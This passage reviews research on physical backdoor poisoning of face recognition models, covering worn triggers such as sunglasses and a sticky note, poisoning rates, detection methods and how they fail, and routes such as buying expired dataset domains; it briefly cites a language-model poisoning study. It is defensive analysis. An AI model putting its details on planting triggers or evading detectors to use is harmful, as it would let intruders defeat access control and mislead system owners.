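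An attack that matched a trigger-wearer with many normally enrolled people would need no insider. Le Roux and colleagues tried this "master face" attack in two ways. They either randomly shuffled the poisoned images' names, or kept the correct names and changed the loss to pull the embeddings of poisoned images towards those of clean faces. The second method requires control over training. Neither exceeded a success rate of 15.2%, and the highest rates came from the models that were worst at ordinary recognition. One would expect this, because training pushes different people's embeddings apart, so a single embedding can hardly be close to many of them.

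Poisoning with correct labels also failed for the small square. The researchers added the square only to photos of the target identity, at a rate of 30%. This presumably means 30% of that person's photos, since one person is unlikely to supply 30% of such a large training set. In the pipeline from the table, the extractor matched 4.1% of pairs with the square and 4.0% without it. Every poisoned photo showed the target's own face, so the network could fit the labels without learning the square. A trigger covering much more of the face did work on the same extractor with correct labels.

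A pattern optimised for one liveness check fooled that check every time when the check was tested alone. But in the complete system, only 7.0% of the fakes with the pattern passed, and the overall success rate was 0.2%. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that alignment damaged the pattern.

### A sticky note on two days

For their camera tests, Le Roux and colleagues first printed the detector's triggers on white paper and showed them to a webcam. The poisoned detector reliably reported the printed pattern as a face, and when an insider and an attacker used the same pattern, the overall success rate was above 95%. The trigger that misplaces landmarks was less reliable because the landmarks flickered between their correct and shifted positions. The researchers didn't calculate a success rate for it.

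The other trigger was a beige sticky note. The researchers photographed it 20 times, held in a hand at different angles, and edited the cropped pictures into training images of faces. They trained a MobileFaceNet extractor with expectation over transformation, a method Athalye and colleagues developed for adversarial examples that averages over random changes. The attack always succeeded on edited test images.

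They then photographed ten people nine times over two days, using the same detector and liveness check as in the table. This gave more than 50 pairs of faces per day. The overall success rate was about 70% when they compared photos from the same day and around 20% when they compared photos from different days. They mention lighting as an example of what changed between the two days, and it may be one reason for the drop.

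The comparison across days is closer to a real attack, because an insider would usually enrol long before anyone else used the trigger. It also exposes a difficulty specific to open-set recognition, where the enrolment photo and the later one must produce embeddings that are close together. A change in lighting between the two photos can therefore prevent a match. Against a closed-set classifier, only the attacker's photo has to activate the backdoor.

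Both figures are rough. Ten people form only 45 different pairs, so the same faces must appear repeatedly in each day's results. The researchers also give no match rate for the same people without the note. In the digital test, the clean version of this extractor matched 3.7% of strangers, which is too low to explain the 70% but could account for a noticeable part of the 20% if the camera system matched strangers as often.

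The 70% result suggests that the digital tests exaggerated the obstacle posed by the liveness check. At least 70% of the attackers' photos with the real note must have passed the check, compared with 20.5% of the photos with an edited square. The check may have reacted to the square's random pixels or to the editing itself, and a photo of a plain piece of paper would contain neither.

It is unclear how much the simulated transformations contributed, because the researchers don't report the ranges they used or results from a model trained without the transformations. Despite the training, the attack failed in handling tests when a hand hid two or more sides of the note, when someone crossed it out with a pen, and when squeezing it made the light on the paper uneven. The backdoor apparently depended on clean edges and a large area of plain beige.

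## How well existing checks find a trigger that is a real object

The owner of a face recognition system usually doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor or which object activates it. Flipping or shrinking test images can disable some triggers without identifying them. Most other checks look for traces of a backdoor in the training data, the finished model or its answers, and researchers designed them mainly for edited images. When Wenger and colleagues ran four of these checks on models with worn objects as triggers, the checks missed most of the backdoors and more than half of the poisoned photos. Newer methods have better results, but those results come from tests on edited images.

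### Four checks and their assumptions

Wenger and colleagues considered seven published checks and tested four, using the original researchers' code.

| Check | What it examines | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The finished model | A small change turns any image into the target identity |
| Activation Clustering | The training images | Poisoned and clean images activate different neurons |
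| Spectral Signatures | The training images | Poisoned images are statistical outliers inside the model |
| STRIP | Each new image at the camera | A trigger still works after blending with another image |

Neural Cleanse takes one name at a time and computes the smallest change that makes the model give that name to every image. In a clean model, turning everyone into Ana should take about as large a change as turning everyone into Ben. A backdoor is a shortcut to one name, so the change for that name should be unusually small. The check expresses this as an anomaly score:

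$$\text{score} = \frac{|s-\tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

Here $s$ is the size of the change for one name, $\tilde{s}$ is the median size over all names, and MAD is the median distance of the sizes from $\tilde{s}$. A score above 2 indicates a backdoor. Suppose the median change covers 1,000 pixels and the MAD is 100. A name that needs a change of 200 pixels scores 5.4, but one that needs 800 scores 1.3 and is not flagged.

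Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures both take all the training images with one label and record how strongly neurons in a late layer respond to each. Activation Clustering sorts these records into two groups, which is meant to separate the real photos of Ana from the poisoned ones. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the records vary most and removes the images farthest from the average along it. The owner then retrains the model on the remaining images.

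STRIP checks photos while the system is in use. It blends a visitor's photo with random clean photos and measures the uncertainty of the model's predictions by their entropy, $H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of person $k$. Blending should make the predictions for an ordinary photo uncertain. In the four-person office, the entropy would be 2 bits if all four names were equally likely. If a green hat still worked as a trigger after blending, the model would keep predicting "Ana" with an entropy near zero, so STRIP flags photos with unusually low entropy.

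### Results on worn objects

Wenger and colleagues tested the six successful objects, leaving out the earrings, at a poisoning rate of 25%. The Neural Cleanse column shows the share of backdoored models that the check flagged. The other columns show the share of poisoned photos that each check found, averaged over ten targets.

| Object | Neural Cleanse | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | STRIP |
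|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 60% | 43% | 44% | 34% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 47% | 41% | 41% |
| Bandana | 0% | 42% | 45% | 39% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 54% | 43% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 48% | 44% | 21% |

Activation Clustering seems to have done no better than guessing. Its false positive rate was 58–74%, so it apparently flagged clean photos more often than poisoned ones.

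Spectral Signatures found almost half of the poisoned photos, but removing the photos it found and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. The attack still worked because roughly 80 of about 143 poisoned photos would remain. With 428 clean photos, that is a poisoning rate of about 16%, and Wenger and colleagues had found that 15–25% was enough for the attack.

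Wenger and colleagues set STRIP to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary photos. At that setting, it flagged 41% of photos with the trigger sunglasses and missed the other 59%. At a door with 200 entries a day, a 5% error rate would also mean about ten false alarms daily.

### Why the assumptions fail

Sunglasses and bandanas cover much of the face, so the change that imitates them may be too large for Neural Cleanse to detect. The small dots were the easiest trigger to find. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the tattoos are also small and Neural Cleanse found none of them. Wenger and colleagues don't report scores for models without a backdoor, so some of the detections could be false alarms.

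The proposed explanation for STRIP's results is that a high-contrast pattern edited into a photo stays visible when the photo is blended with another, while a worn object fades. The thin outline tattoo, which STRIP found least often, fits this explanation.

They think Activation Clustering fails because worn objects resemble things the network already recognises. A random block of pixels is unlike anything in a normal face photo, but normal face photos can include glasses and marks on the skin. To test this explanation, they measured how closely the neurons' responses to clean photos correlated with their responses to photos with an object. A correlation of 1 would mean that the responses rose and fell together exactly. It was 0.60–0.86 in the last convolutional layer and 0.33–0.74 in the last fully connected layer, which comes later in the network.

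These correlations don't predict which objects were hard to detect. Activation Clustering found 47% of the sunglasses photos and 54% of the outline tattoo photos, even though the sunglasses should have been easier to find because they had the lowest correlation in the later layer (0.33, compared with 0.69 for the tattoo).

The high poisoning rate may be another reason for the failures, although Wenger and colleagues don't discuss it. Each volunteer had about 43 clean training photos, and the attacker added about 143 poisoned ones under the target's name. Around 77% of the photos with that name were poisoned, so a method that looks for outliers may well remove the clean ones instead.

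The published comparison doesn't include a digital trigger in the same ten-person models, so it doesn't show how much of the failure was due to using real objects. The results are good evidence that these checks can miss a worn trigger, but weaker evidence about why.

The journal version of PTB has the same problem, but worse. Xue and colleagues report in the abstract that the attack evaded three defences, and add in the highlights that all three work against digital backdoors. Neither summary names the defences or gives detection rates, so a defence counted as a failure could have found none of the poisoned photos or, say, 40% of them.

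### Searching a collection of accessories

Neural Cleanse can produce a patch of coloured noise that nobody could wear. Raj and colleagues use such a patch only as a clue, and then look for a real accessory that resembles it. They first compute a change $v$ that turns clean images into the suspected target $y_t$:

$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(\theta,x+v,y_t)+\lambda_1\text{TV}(v)+\lambda_2\lVert v\rVert_1\big]$$

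The first term rewards changes that make the model output the target's name on many images $x$. TV, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so the second term favours smooth areas over speckles. The third keeps the change small. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the three terms. The method then slides pictures of accessories over $v$ at different sizes to find the best fit for each. Finally, it pastes the accessories onto clean photos and ranks the accessories by how often the model outputs the target.

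For each of their 50 backdoored networks, Raj and colleagues checked whether the five highest-ranked accessories included one of the same type and colour as the trigger, such as a red hat. They did for 37 networks (74%). The rate was 66% without the smoothness term, and 56% for a brute-force search that tried every accessory at many positions and sizes. When they added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the rate fell to 68% for their method and 38% for brute force.

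The search depends on the owner guessing the right kinds of object. The attacker's and the defender's collections both contained sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and fake moustaches, but a sticky note or a face tattoo might have no close match in the defender's collection. Raj and colleagues edited all the triggers into the images and didn't test worn objects. The search might work for those too, because real and edited sunglasses activated the same backdoor about equally often in Wenger and colleagues' tests.

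Deciding whether a network has a backdoor proved harder. Raj and colleagues ran the search for every name in ten clean and ten poisoned networks, and flagged a network if some accessory made it give one name to more than 80% of images. The test caught 94% of the poisoned networks, averaged over ten repetitions, but also flagged half of the clean ones. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 50 flagged models would actually have one. Raj and colleagues suggest that the false alarms reveal unintended weaknesses in the clean networks. An owner might want to know about those weaknesses, but they aren't evidence of an attack.

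### Asking vision-language models

In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) showed each image to five vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, and asked them to find suspicious marks such as stickers, unnatural make-up or glasses that look digitally inserted. They counted an image as poisoned if at least three models reported something suspicious.

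The test used 100 images from each of two face collections and 100 from CIFAR-10. The majority vote caught all 27 poisoned face images and wrongly flagged six of the 173 clean ones. Because there were only 27 poisoned images, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 87%. Individually, the five models differed widely. On one face collection, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48% of the clean images and missed three of the ten poisoned ones. GPT-4.1 did slightly better than the vote, with no mistakes on either face collection.

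The triggers were digital make-up and patches, and the model was prompted to look for signs of editing. A photo of someone wearing real sunglasses has no such signs, so even a much more capable model would have no reason to flag it. Flagging every photo with sunglasses would catch it, but would also flag many harmless photos. For poisoned photos with false names, it might be more useful to check whether the face matches the other photos under the same name.

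Wahida and colleagues also repair flagged images by computing a correction that makes a clean classifier give the right name. They report success on every poisoned image. But because that classifier never had the backdoor, the test doesn't show that the correction would stop a poisoned model from responding to the trigger. The calculation also needs the right name in advance, which a camera system doesn't have when it is identifying someone.

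### Protecting open-set systems

Neural Cleanse and STRIP examine the names a classifier outputs, but an open-set extractor outputs only embeddings. Unnervik's thesis and the related study of model pairing instead compare the embeddings of two extractors. Independently trained extractors use different coordinates for the same face, so the method first fits a linear translation from one extractor's coordinates to the other's. It then runs each new photo through both extractors and checks whether the translated embedding matches the other extractor's embedding. If only one extractor were poisoned, the two embeddings would not match for a photo of Bruce Lee with the checkerboard.

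Le Roux and colleagues expect model pairing to work for triggers that anyone can wear, but they didn't test it. They point out that it requires several networks running in parallel, at least one of them known to be clean. Glasses change the embeddings of clean extractors too, so the paired networks' outputs might differ for innocent visitors who wear them. The owner would have to set the alarm threshold using photos of people in ordinary accessories.

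Networks tend to learn a trigger faster than a face, and Le Roux and colleagues use this in a training-time defence called Early Identity Pruning. Every 500 batches, it deletes the identity that the network recognises best, until ten are gone. In tests on five extractor architectures, it removed the poisoned identity early each time, and the attack success rate had fallen to zero by batch 3,000. The extractors still performed about as well as normally trained ones.

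The defence removes at least nine innocent identities. This hardly matters in a training set with thousands of people, but it would remove nearly everyone from the ten-person classifiers in Wenger and colleagues' study. The defence also depends on the trigger being easy to learn. Le Roux and colleagues saw the difference in learning speed when they trained networks from scratch, but their main attacks started from extractors that already recognised faces. They report no test of the defence on their sticky note, which the network might learn more slowly because its appearance varies.

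They also recommend large training sets with many people and a limit on the number of images per person, which caps how many poisoned images can carry one target's name. In a set of five million images, a maximum of 500 per person would keep a single target's share at 0.01%, the poisoning rate at which their small square trigger failed. This threshold could differ for another trigger or batch size. They recommend existing backdoor defences for the liveness check, which is an ordinary two-way classifier. They leave the search for suspicious embeddings among enrolled users to future work, although their attack depends on an insider who enrols with the trigger.

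### Removing one trigger may leave others

If a model's owner discovers that green sunglasses activate a backdoor, they could try to repair it by retraining the model on photos of people wearing those sunglasses, labeled with their correct names. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this can disable the sunglasses as a trigger without removing the weakness that made them work.

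Their argument concerns the features inside the network, the numbers it computes from an image just before choosing a label. They average these features over clean images and again over the same images with the trigger. The difference gives a "backdoor direction":

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trigger}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{trigger}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

They then moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures along $d$ without adding the trigger. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% after 60% of the distance that the trigger would have moved them, and to nearly 100% after the full distance. Any other change to a picture that moves its features in the same direction should therefore have a similar effect.

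To find such changes, Abad and colleagues adjusted the pixels of each picture to increase both the target's probability and the movement along $d$. They tested this on networks repaired by two published methods: BAN, which retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD, which retrains it to imitate the internal responses of a clean network. On CIFAR-10, the repairs reduced the original triggers' success rate to 8–21% (chance is about 10%), but the newly computed changes still succeeded on 63–87% of pictures.

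Part of that success may be unrelated to the backdoor. An attacker can compute adversarial examples for clean models too, and Abad and colleagues don't report how often the same search succeeds on one. The direction $d$ may also include ordinary features of the target class. The search produces changes specific to each picture, so nobody could wear one as an accessory.

The evidence from accessories is more relevant to a door camera. Hats activated Wenger and colleagues' bandana backdoor, and Raj and colleagues found substitutes that worked for most of their triggers. Wenger and colleagues also retrained the bandana models with correctly labelled photos of people in five other bandanas. After that, the 26 other accessories activated the backdoor much less often, but still sometimes did. An owner who repairs a model with photos of one object should test similar objects afterwards. Substitutes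 also make a backdoor easier to discover, because a search doesn't have to find the attacker's exact object.

### What a physical test needs

A test of a suspected trigger needs three sets of camera photos, each answering a different question:

| Photos | What it means if the model often gives the target's name |
|---|---|
| People with the object, under varied conditions | The backdoor may work through a camera |
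| The same people and conditions, without the object | The person, camera or conditions can cause the error |
| The same people and conditions, with similar objects | The backdoor isn't specific to the suspected object |

Comparing photos with and without the object, taken in the same session, from the same position and in the same light, shows how much the object affects the model's output. Xue and colleagues don't report this comparison. Tests with similar objects should include some that share the trigger's colour and some that share its shape, because the model could be responding to either.

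Testers should vary angle, distance and lighting one at a time and then together, and report a separate result for each condition. The people wearing the trigger should be people whose photos the attacker didn't use, since the model may otherwise have learned their faces. In an open-set system, enrolment and testing should take place on different days, because the sticky note worked much less well when they were on different days than on the same day.

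The number of people matters more than the number of photos of each person, because photos of the same person tend to succeed or fail together. Even if all the photos were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 failures in a row, and as high as 2% after 150, at 95% confidence.

A buyer who doesn't suspect a particular object can photograph volunteers in a range of ordinary accessories and check whether the model repeatedly misidentifies them under one name. In an open-set system, the equivalent sign is that different people match each other when they wear the same object. The buyer should also run the photos through a clean model for comparison, because glasses can make strangers match without any backdoor. A negative result applies only to the accessories the volunteers wore.

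## What a low poisoning rate says about the threat

Xue and colleagues describe the 0.5% poisoning rate in their PTB experiments as very small, but the 50 poisoned images made up a third of the photos under the target's name. The poisoning rate is the attacker's share of all the training images, so it falls whenever the owner collects more clean photos, even if the attacker does the same work. A low rate is therefore a poor guide to how hard an attack is to carry out or notice.

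### The same images at different rates

The table compares the poisoned training data in three camera tests. For 2017, it gives a range of 40 to 200 images. With 40, the attack always worked for two of the five people who wore the sunglasses, and 200 was the most that Chen and colleagues used.

| Camera test | Poisoned images | All training images | Poisoning rate | Share of the target's images |
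|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, 2017 | 40–200 | About 600,000 | 0.007–0.03% | About 8–30% |
| Seven worn objects, 2021 | About 143 | About 571 | 25% | About 77% |
| PTB, 2021 | 50 | 10,050 | 0.5% | 33% |

The 8–30% figure assumes a target with about 470 clean photos, the average in that collection. Photo counts varied widely between people, and for someone with only 100 clean photos the share would be 29–67%.

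The highest poisoning rate is about 3,700 times the lowest, but the largest number of poisoned images is only five times the smallest. Most of the difference comes from the clean data. The 50 photos in the PTB test would be 10.5% of the training data if the owner had only the 428 clean photos that Wenger and colleagues used, and 0.008% if the owner had 600,000. (They wouldn't necessarily work equally well in both.)

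Wenger and colleagues considered a poisoning rate of 15–25% necessary, which means about 76 to 143 poisoned images alongside their 428 clean photos. Their other experiments suggest that this percentage wouldn't hold for a larger set. In a small test on everyday objects such as mugs and backpacks, they used a yellow emoji sticker as the trigger and about twice as many clean photos. Attack success levelled off at around 90% once the poisoning rate reached 5–10%, or roughly 45 to 100 images if they split the photos in the same way.

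They also tested the sunglasses and the bandana in models that recognised up to 500 people, and both still succeeded more than 95% of the time. They don't say how many images they poisoned. If they again used about 143, and took the clean photos from the full FaceScrub collection of about 100,000, the poisoning rate was near 0.1%.

### No fixed number of images

The three camera studies don't show whether 50 to 200 poisoned images are enough for any training set, because none of them changed only the amount of clean data while keeping the trigger, the network and the poisoned images the same. The studies also used different networks and objects, and Chen and colleagues counted a success only if the model was more than 85% confident.

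The counts may be similar because staging photos takes time. Chen and colleagues had 20 real photos for each attack and added edited ones. Wenger and colleagues took around 380 photos of each object and needed some of them for testing. Xue and colleagues never used more than 100 poisoned photos. Researchers who photograph volunteers will probably end up with tens or hundreds of images, regardless of the minimum an attack needs.

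In attacks that use edited images, the trigger alone can change the number of poisoned images needed about a hundredfold. Chen and colleagues blended a pattern of random noise into whole pictures and reached an attack success rate of 99.86% on VGG-Face with 11 poisoned images. With a Hello Kitty cartoon, blended in more faintly, they needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 92.70%. The network and the clean data were the same in both cases.

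In open-set recognition, even hundreds of poisoned images may be too few to plant a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues trained on MS1MV2, which contains several million photos. Their small square failed at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, which is several hundred images, but worked at 0.05%, which is a few thousand.

### What PTB's 0.5% leaves out

Counting files also understates how many poisoned images the network was trained on in the PTB experiments. Random transformations during training added about 750 new versions of the poisoned photos to the 50 originals.

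An attacker who controls only the data would need 800 files to supply as many different pictures in advance. Adding those files to the 10,000 clean images would give a poisoning rate of 7.4%, about 15 times the published rate.

| Poisoned files | Different pictures | Poisoning rate | Share of the target's images | Times the network trains on a poisoned image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, transformed during training | About 800 | 0.5% | 33% | 1,500 |
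| 100 fixed files | 100 | 1.0% | 50% | 3,000 |
| 200 fixed files | 200 | 2.0% | 67% | 6,000 |
| 800 fixed files | 800 | 7.4% | 89% | 24,000 |

The attack might need fewer than 800 files, because with that many the network would train on poisoned images 16 times as often as it did in the PTB experiments. None of the three camera studies tested how many fixed, transformed files would match the result.

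A poisoning rate as low as 0.5% is most useful to an attacker who can only slip images into a dataset that other people might inspect, but that attacker can't run PTB as published. A company that trains the whole model can run PTB, but it has little reason to keep the rate low because its customers may never see the training data. PTB at a 0.5% rate best fits a narrower case, in which the attacker can change the training program while someone else supplies or checks the images.

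### Exposure to poisoned images

A network's exposure, the number of times it trains on poisoned images, can change a great deal while the poisoning rate stays the same. In their 2017 experiments, Chen and colleagues drew 90 images of each person on every pass because some people had many more photos than others. If the target had 470 clean photos and 40 poisoned ones, about 7 of the 90 would be poisoned. If the target had only 100 clean photos, about 26 would be. Over all 450 passes, the network would train on poisoned images roughly 3,200 times in the first case and 11,600 times in the second. Someone with few photos could therefore be a much easier target at the same poisoning rate.

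In *GHOSTSPLAT*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that turn a few photos into a three-dimensional scene. The trigger, a faint pattern in the input photos, made the network insert or remove something in the scene. They varied the poisoning rate while keeping training fixed at 4,000 steps. The attack never worked when 5–10% of the training examples were poisoned, but it succeeded 75% of the time at 25% and 90% of the time at 50%.

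Gao and colleagues warn against reading those results as evidence of a threshold somewhere between 10% and 25%, because in a fixed number of steps, a higher rate also means more exposure to poisoned examples. At 10%, about 400 of the 4,000 steps would use poisoned examples, compared with about 1,000 at 25%. Training for 10,000 steps at 10% would also provide 1,000 poisoned steps. If the attack then worked, the low rate couldn't have been what prevented it from working at 4,000 steps, but they don't report such a run.

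Variety may matter as well as repetition. On another of their networks, the success rate rose from 36% with 39 training scenes to about 70–75% with 1,300, but was only 65% with 3,900. This weakly suggests that an attacker wouldn't need all 800 versions of a face photo. The experiments used digital triggers and no faces, and the attacker controlled training, so the percentages don't carry over to a door camera.

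Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. They kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while changing the amount of clean text. The camera studies lack this experiment, and the language-model result can't be used to determine how many poisoned images a backdoor in a face recognition model would require.

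Long gaps between poisoned images could also matter. Le Roux and colleagues attribute their failure at a 0.01% poisoning rate to these gaps, since only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned image. In the PTB experiments, which used 64 images per batch, roughly one batch in three did. This difference is consistent with their explanation but barely tests it, because the two set-ups differ in so many other ways.

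### Who could add the images

Chen and colleagues argue that one member of a data collection team could add a few dozen images without anyone noticing. This is plausible for a training set of 600,000 images. But at a small company that trains a classifier on its own staff, the same person would have to file dozens of pictures of other people under one colleague's name, which is easier to notice.

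An insider with that much access might not need a trigger. They could file photos of an accomplice under the colleague's name, and the model would probably learn to identify the accomplice as the colleague. But a trigger can also work for people the attacker recruits later, and the eventual intruder's face doesn't have to appear in the training data.

A backdoor can also come from an outside supplier. Wenger and colleagues point out that many large technology companies use crowd workers to collect and clean data. Le Roux and colleagues add that operators often obtain data, training or finished networks from other companies. A complete system may contain a detector, a liveness check and a feature extractor from three different suppliers, and an attack could enter through any of them. If a supplier delivers a finished network, the operator can't find the poisoned images by checking its own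 photos.

Some training images come from the web. Certain public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When the domain name of a listed site expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of three face collections was open to this:

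| Collection | Photos | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17% (about 4,400 photos) |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% (about 610 photos) |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% (about 190 photos) |

For $1,000, an attacker could therefore control about as many images as the camera tests used, or many more. But the attacker can't choose the names, because each replacement picture appears under the name the dataset lists for that address. If the vulnerable FaceScrub photos are spread evenly over its 530 people, someone who bought every expired domain would control only eight or nine photos of any one target. For VGG Face, which has 2,622 people, the figure would be about 37. Some people could be far more exposed than average, for instance if many of their photos came from a single abandoned fan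 site.

A web attack of this kind would also plant the backdoor in a model that recognises celebrities. If a company uses that model's feature extractor to recognise its employees, someone still has to enrol with the trigger. An insider willing to do that may be able to fool an unpoisoned system too.

Dataset publishers can make substitution much harder by listing a digital fingerprint of each original file, provided users check it. This protects against later changes, but not against an image that was already poisoned when the publisher made the list.

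### What a reviewer could notice

A low rate does help an attacker evade checks that treat the training set as a single pool. If a reviewer looks at 1,000 random images out of 600,000, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned image is about 6% if there are 40 and 28% if there are 200. The reviewer would also have to notice that the face and the name don't match, which is difficult with a single photo of a stranger.

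Simple statistical filtering may not help either. Chen and colleagues calculated the average of all the training images and removed the 5% that differed from it most, which would be around 30,000 images. None of the poisoned images were among them. They tested this on their single-photo attack and on faintly blended glasses, so an opaque pair might have been easier to find.

Counting the photos under each name would have exposed the PTB attack. The target had 150 training images, and everyone else had 100. In the ten-person experiment, the target had about 186 photos and the others about 43 each. Chen and colleagues note, however, that the count is useless if people already have very different numbers of photos, as they did in the 2017 dataset. An attacker who can replace images instead of adding them could also keep the count unchanged.

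The limit on images per person that Le Roux and colleagues recommend has a similar weakness. It should help against attacks that need hundreds or thousands of images, but a limit of 500 wouldn't remove any of the 50 PTB photos. If the owner kept 100 random photos of each person, about 33 of the target's would still be poisoned, the same share as without the limit.

Checking photos name by name makes better use of a reviewer's time, especially if the reviewer starts with the people an attacker would most like to impersonate. Suppose five people in the PTB dataset had access to a server room, and the target was one of them. Ten random photos of each would have a 98.5% chance of including at least one poisoned image, compared with 22% for fifty random photos from the whole dataset. The wrong faces would also be easier to spot next to photos of the right person, and software could make the same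 comparison with a feature extractor that the owner trusts. Poisoned images that keep their correct names would pass this check, but such attacks have mostly needed other kinds of trigger or been less successful.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In all these studies, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, in face recognition models they had trained or obtained for the purpose. Their experiments show that an attack can work under particular conditions, but they can't show whether, or how often, anyone has used one against a real system.

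Wenger and colleagues nevertheless call physical backdoors a serious real-world threat. The experiments give better evidence that the attacks are possible than that the threat is serious. Its seriousness also depends on how many people could tamper with the training data and whether they have an easier way in, such as stealing a badge or walking through a door that someone holds open.

A lack of public reports wouldn't be very reassuring either. If a backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged, the operator has little reason to investigate, and after a successful attack the entry log would show an ordinary visit by the target.
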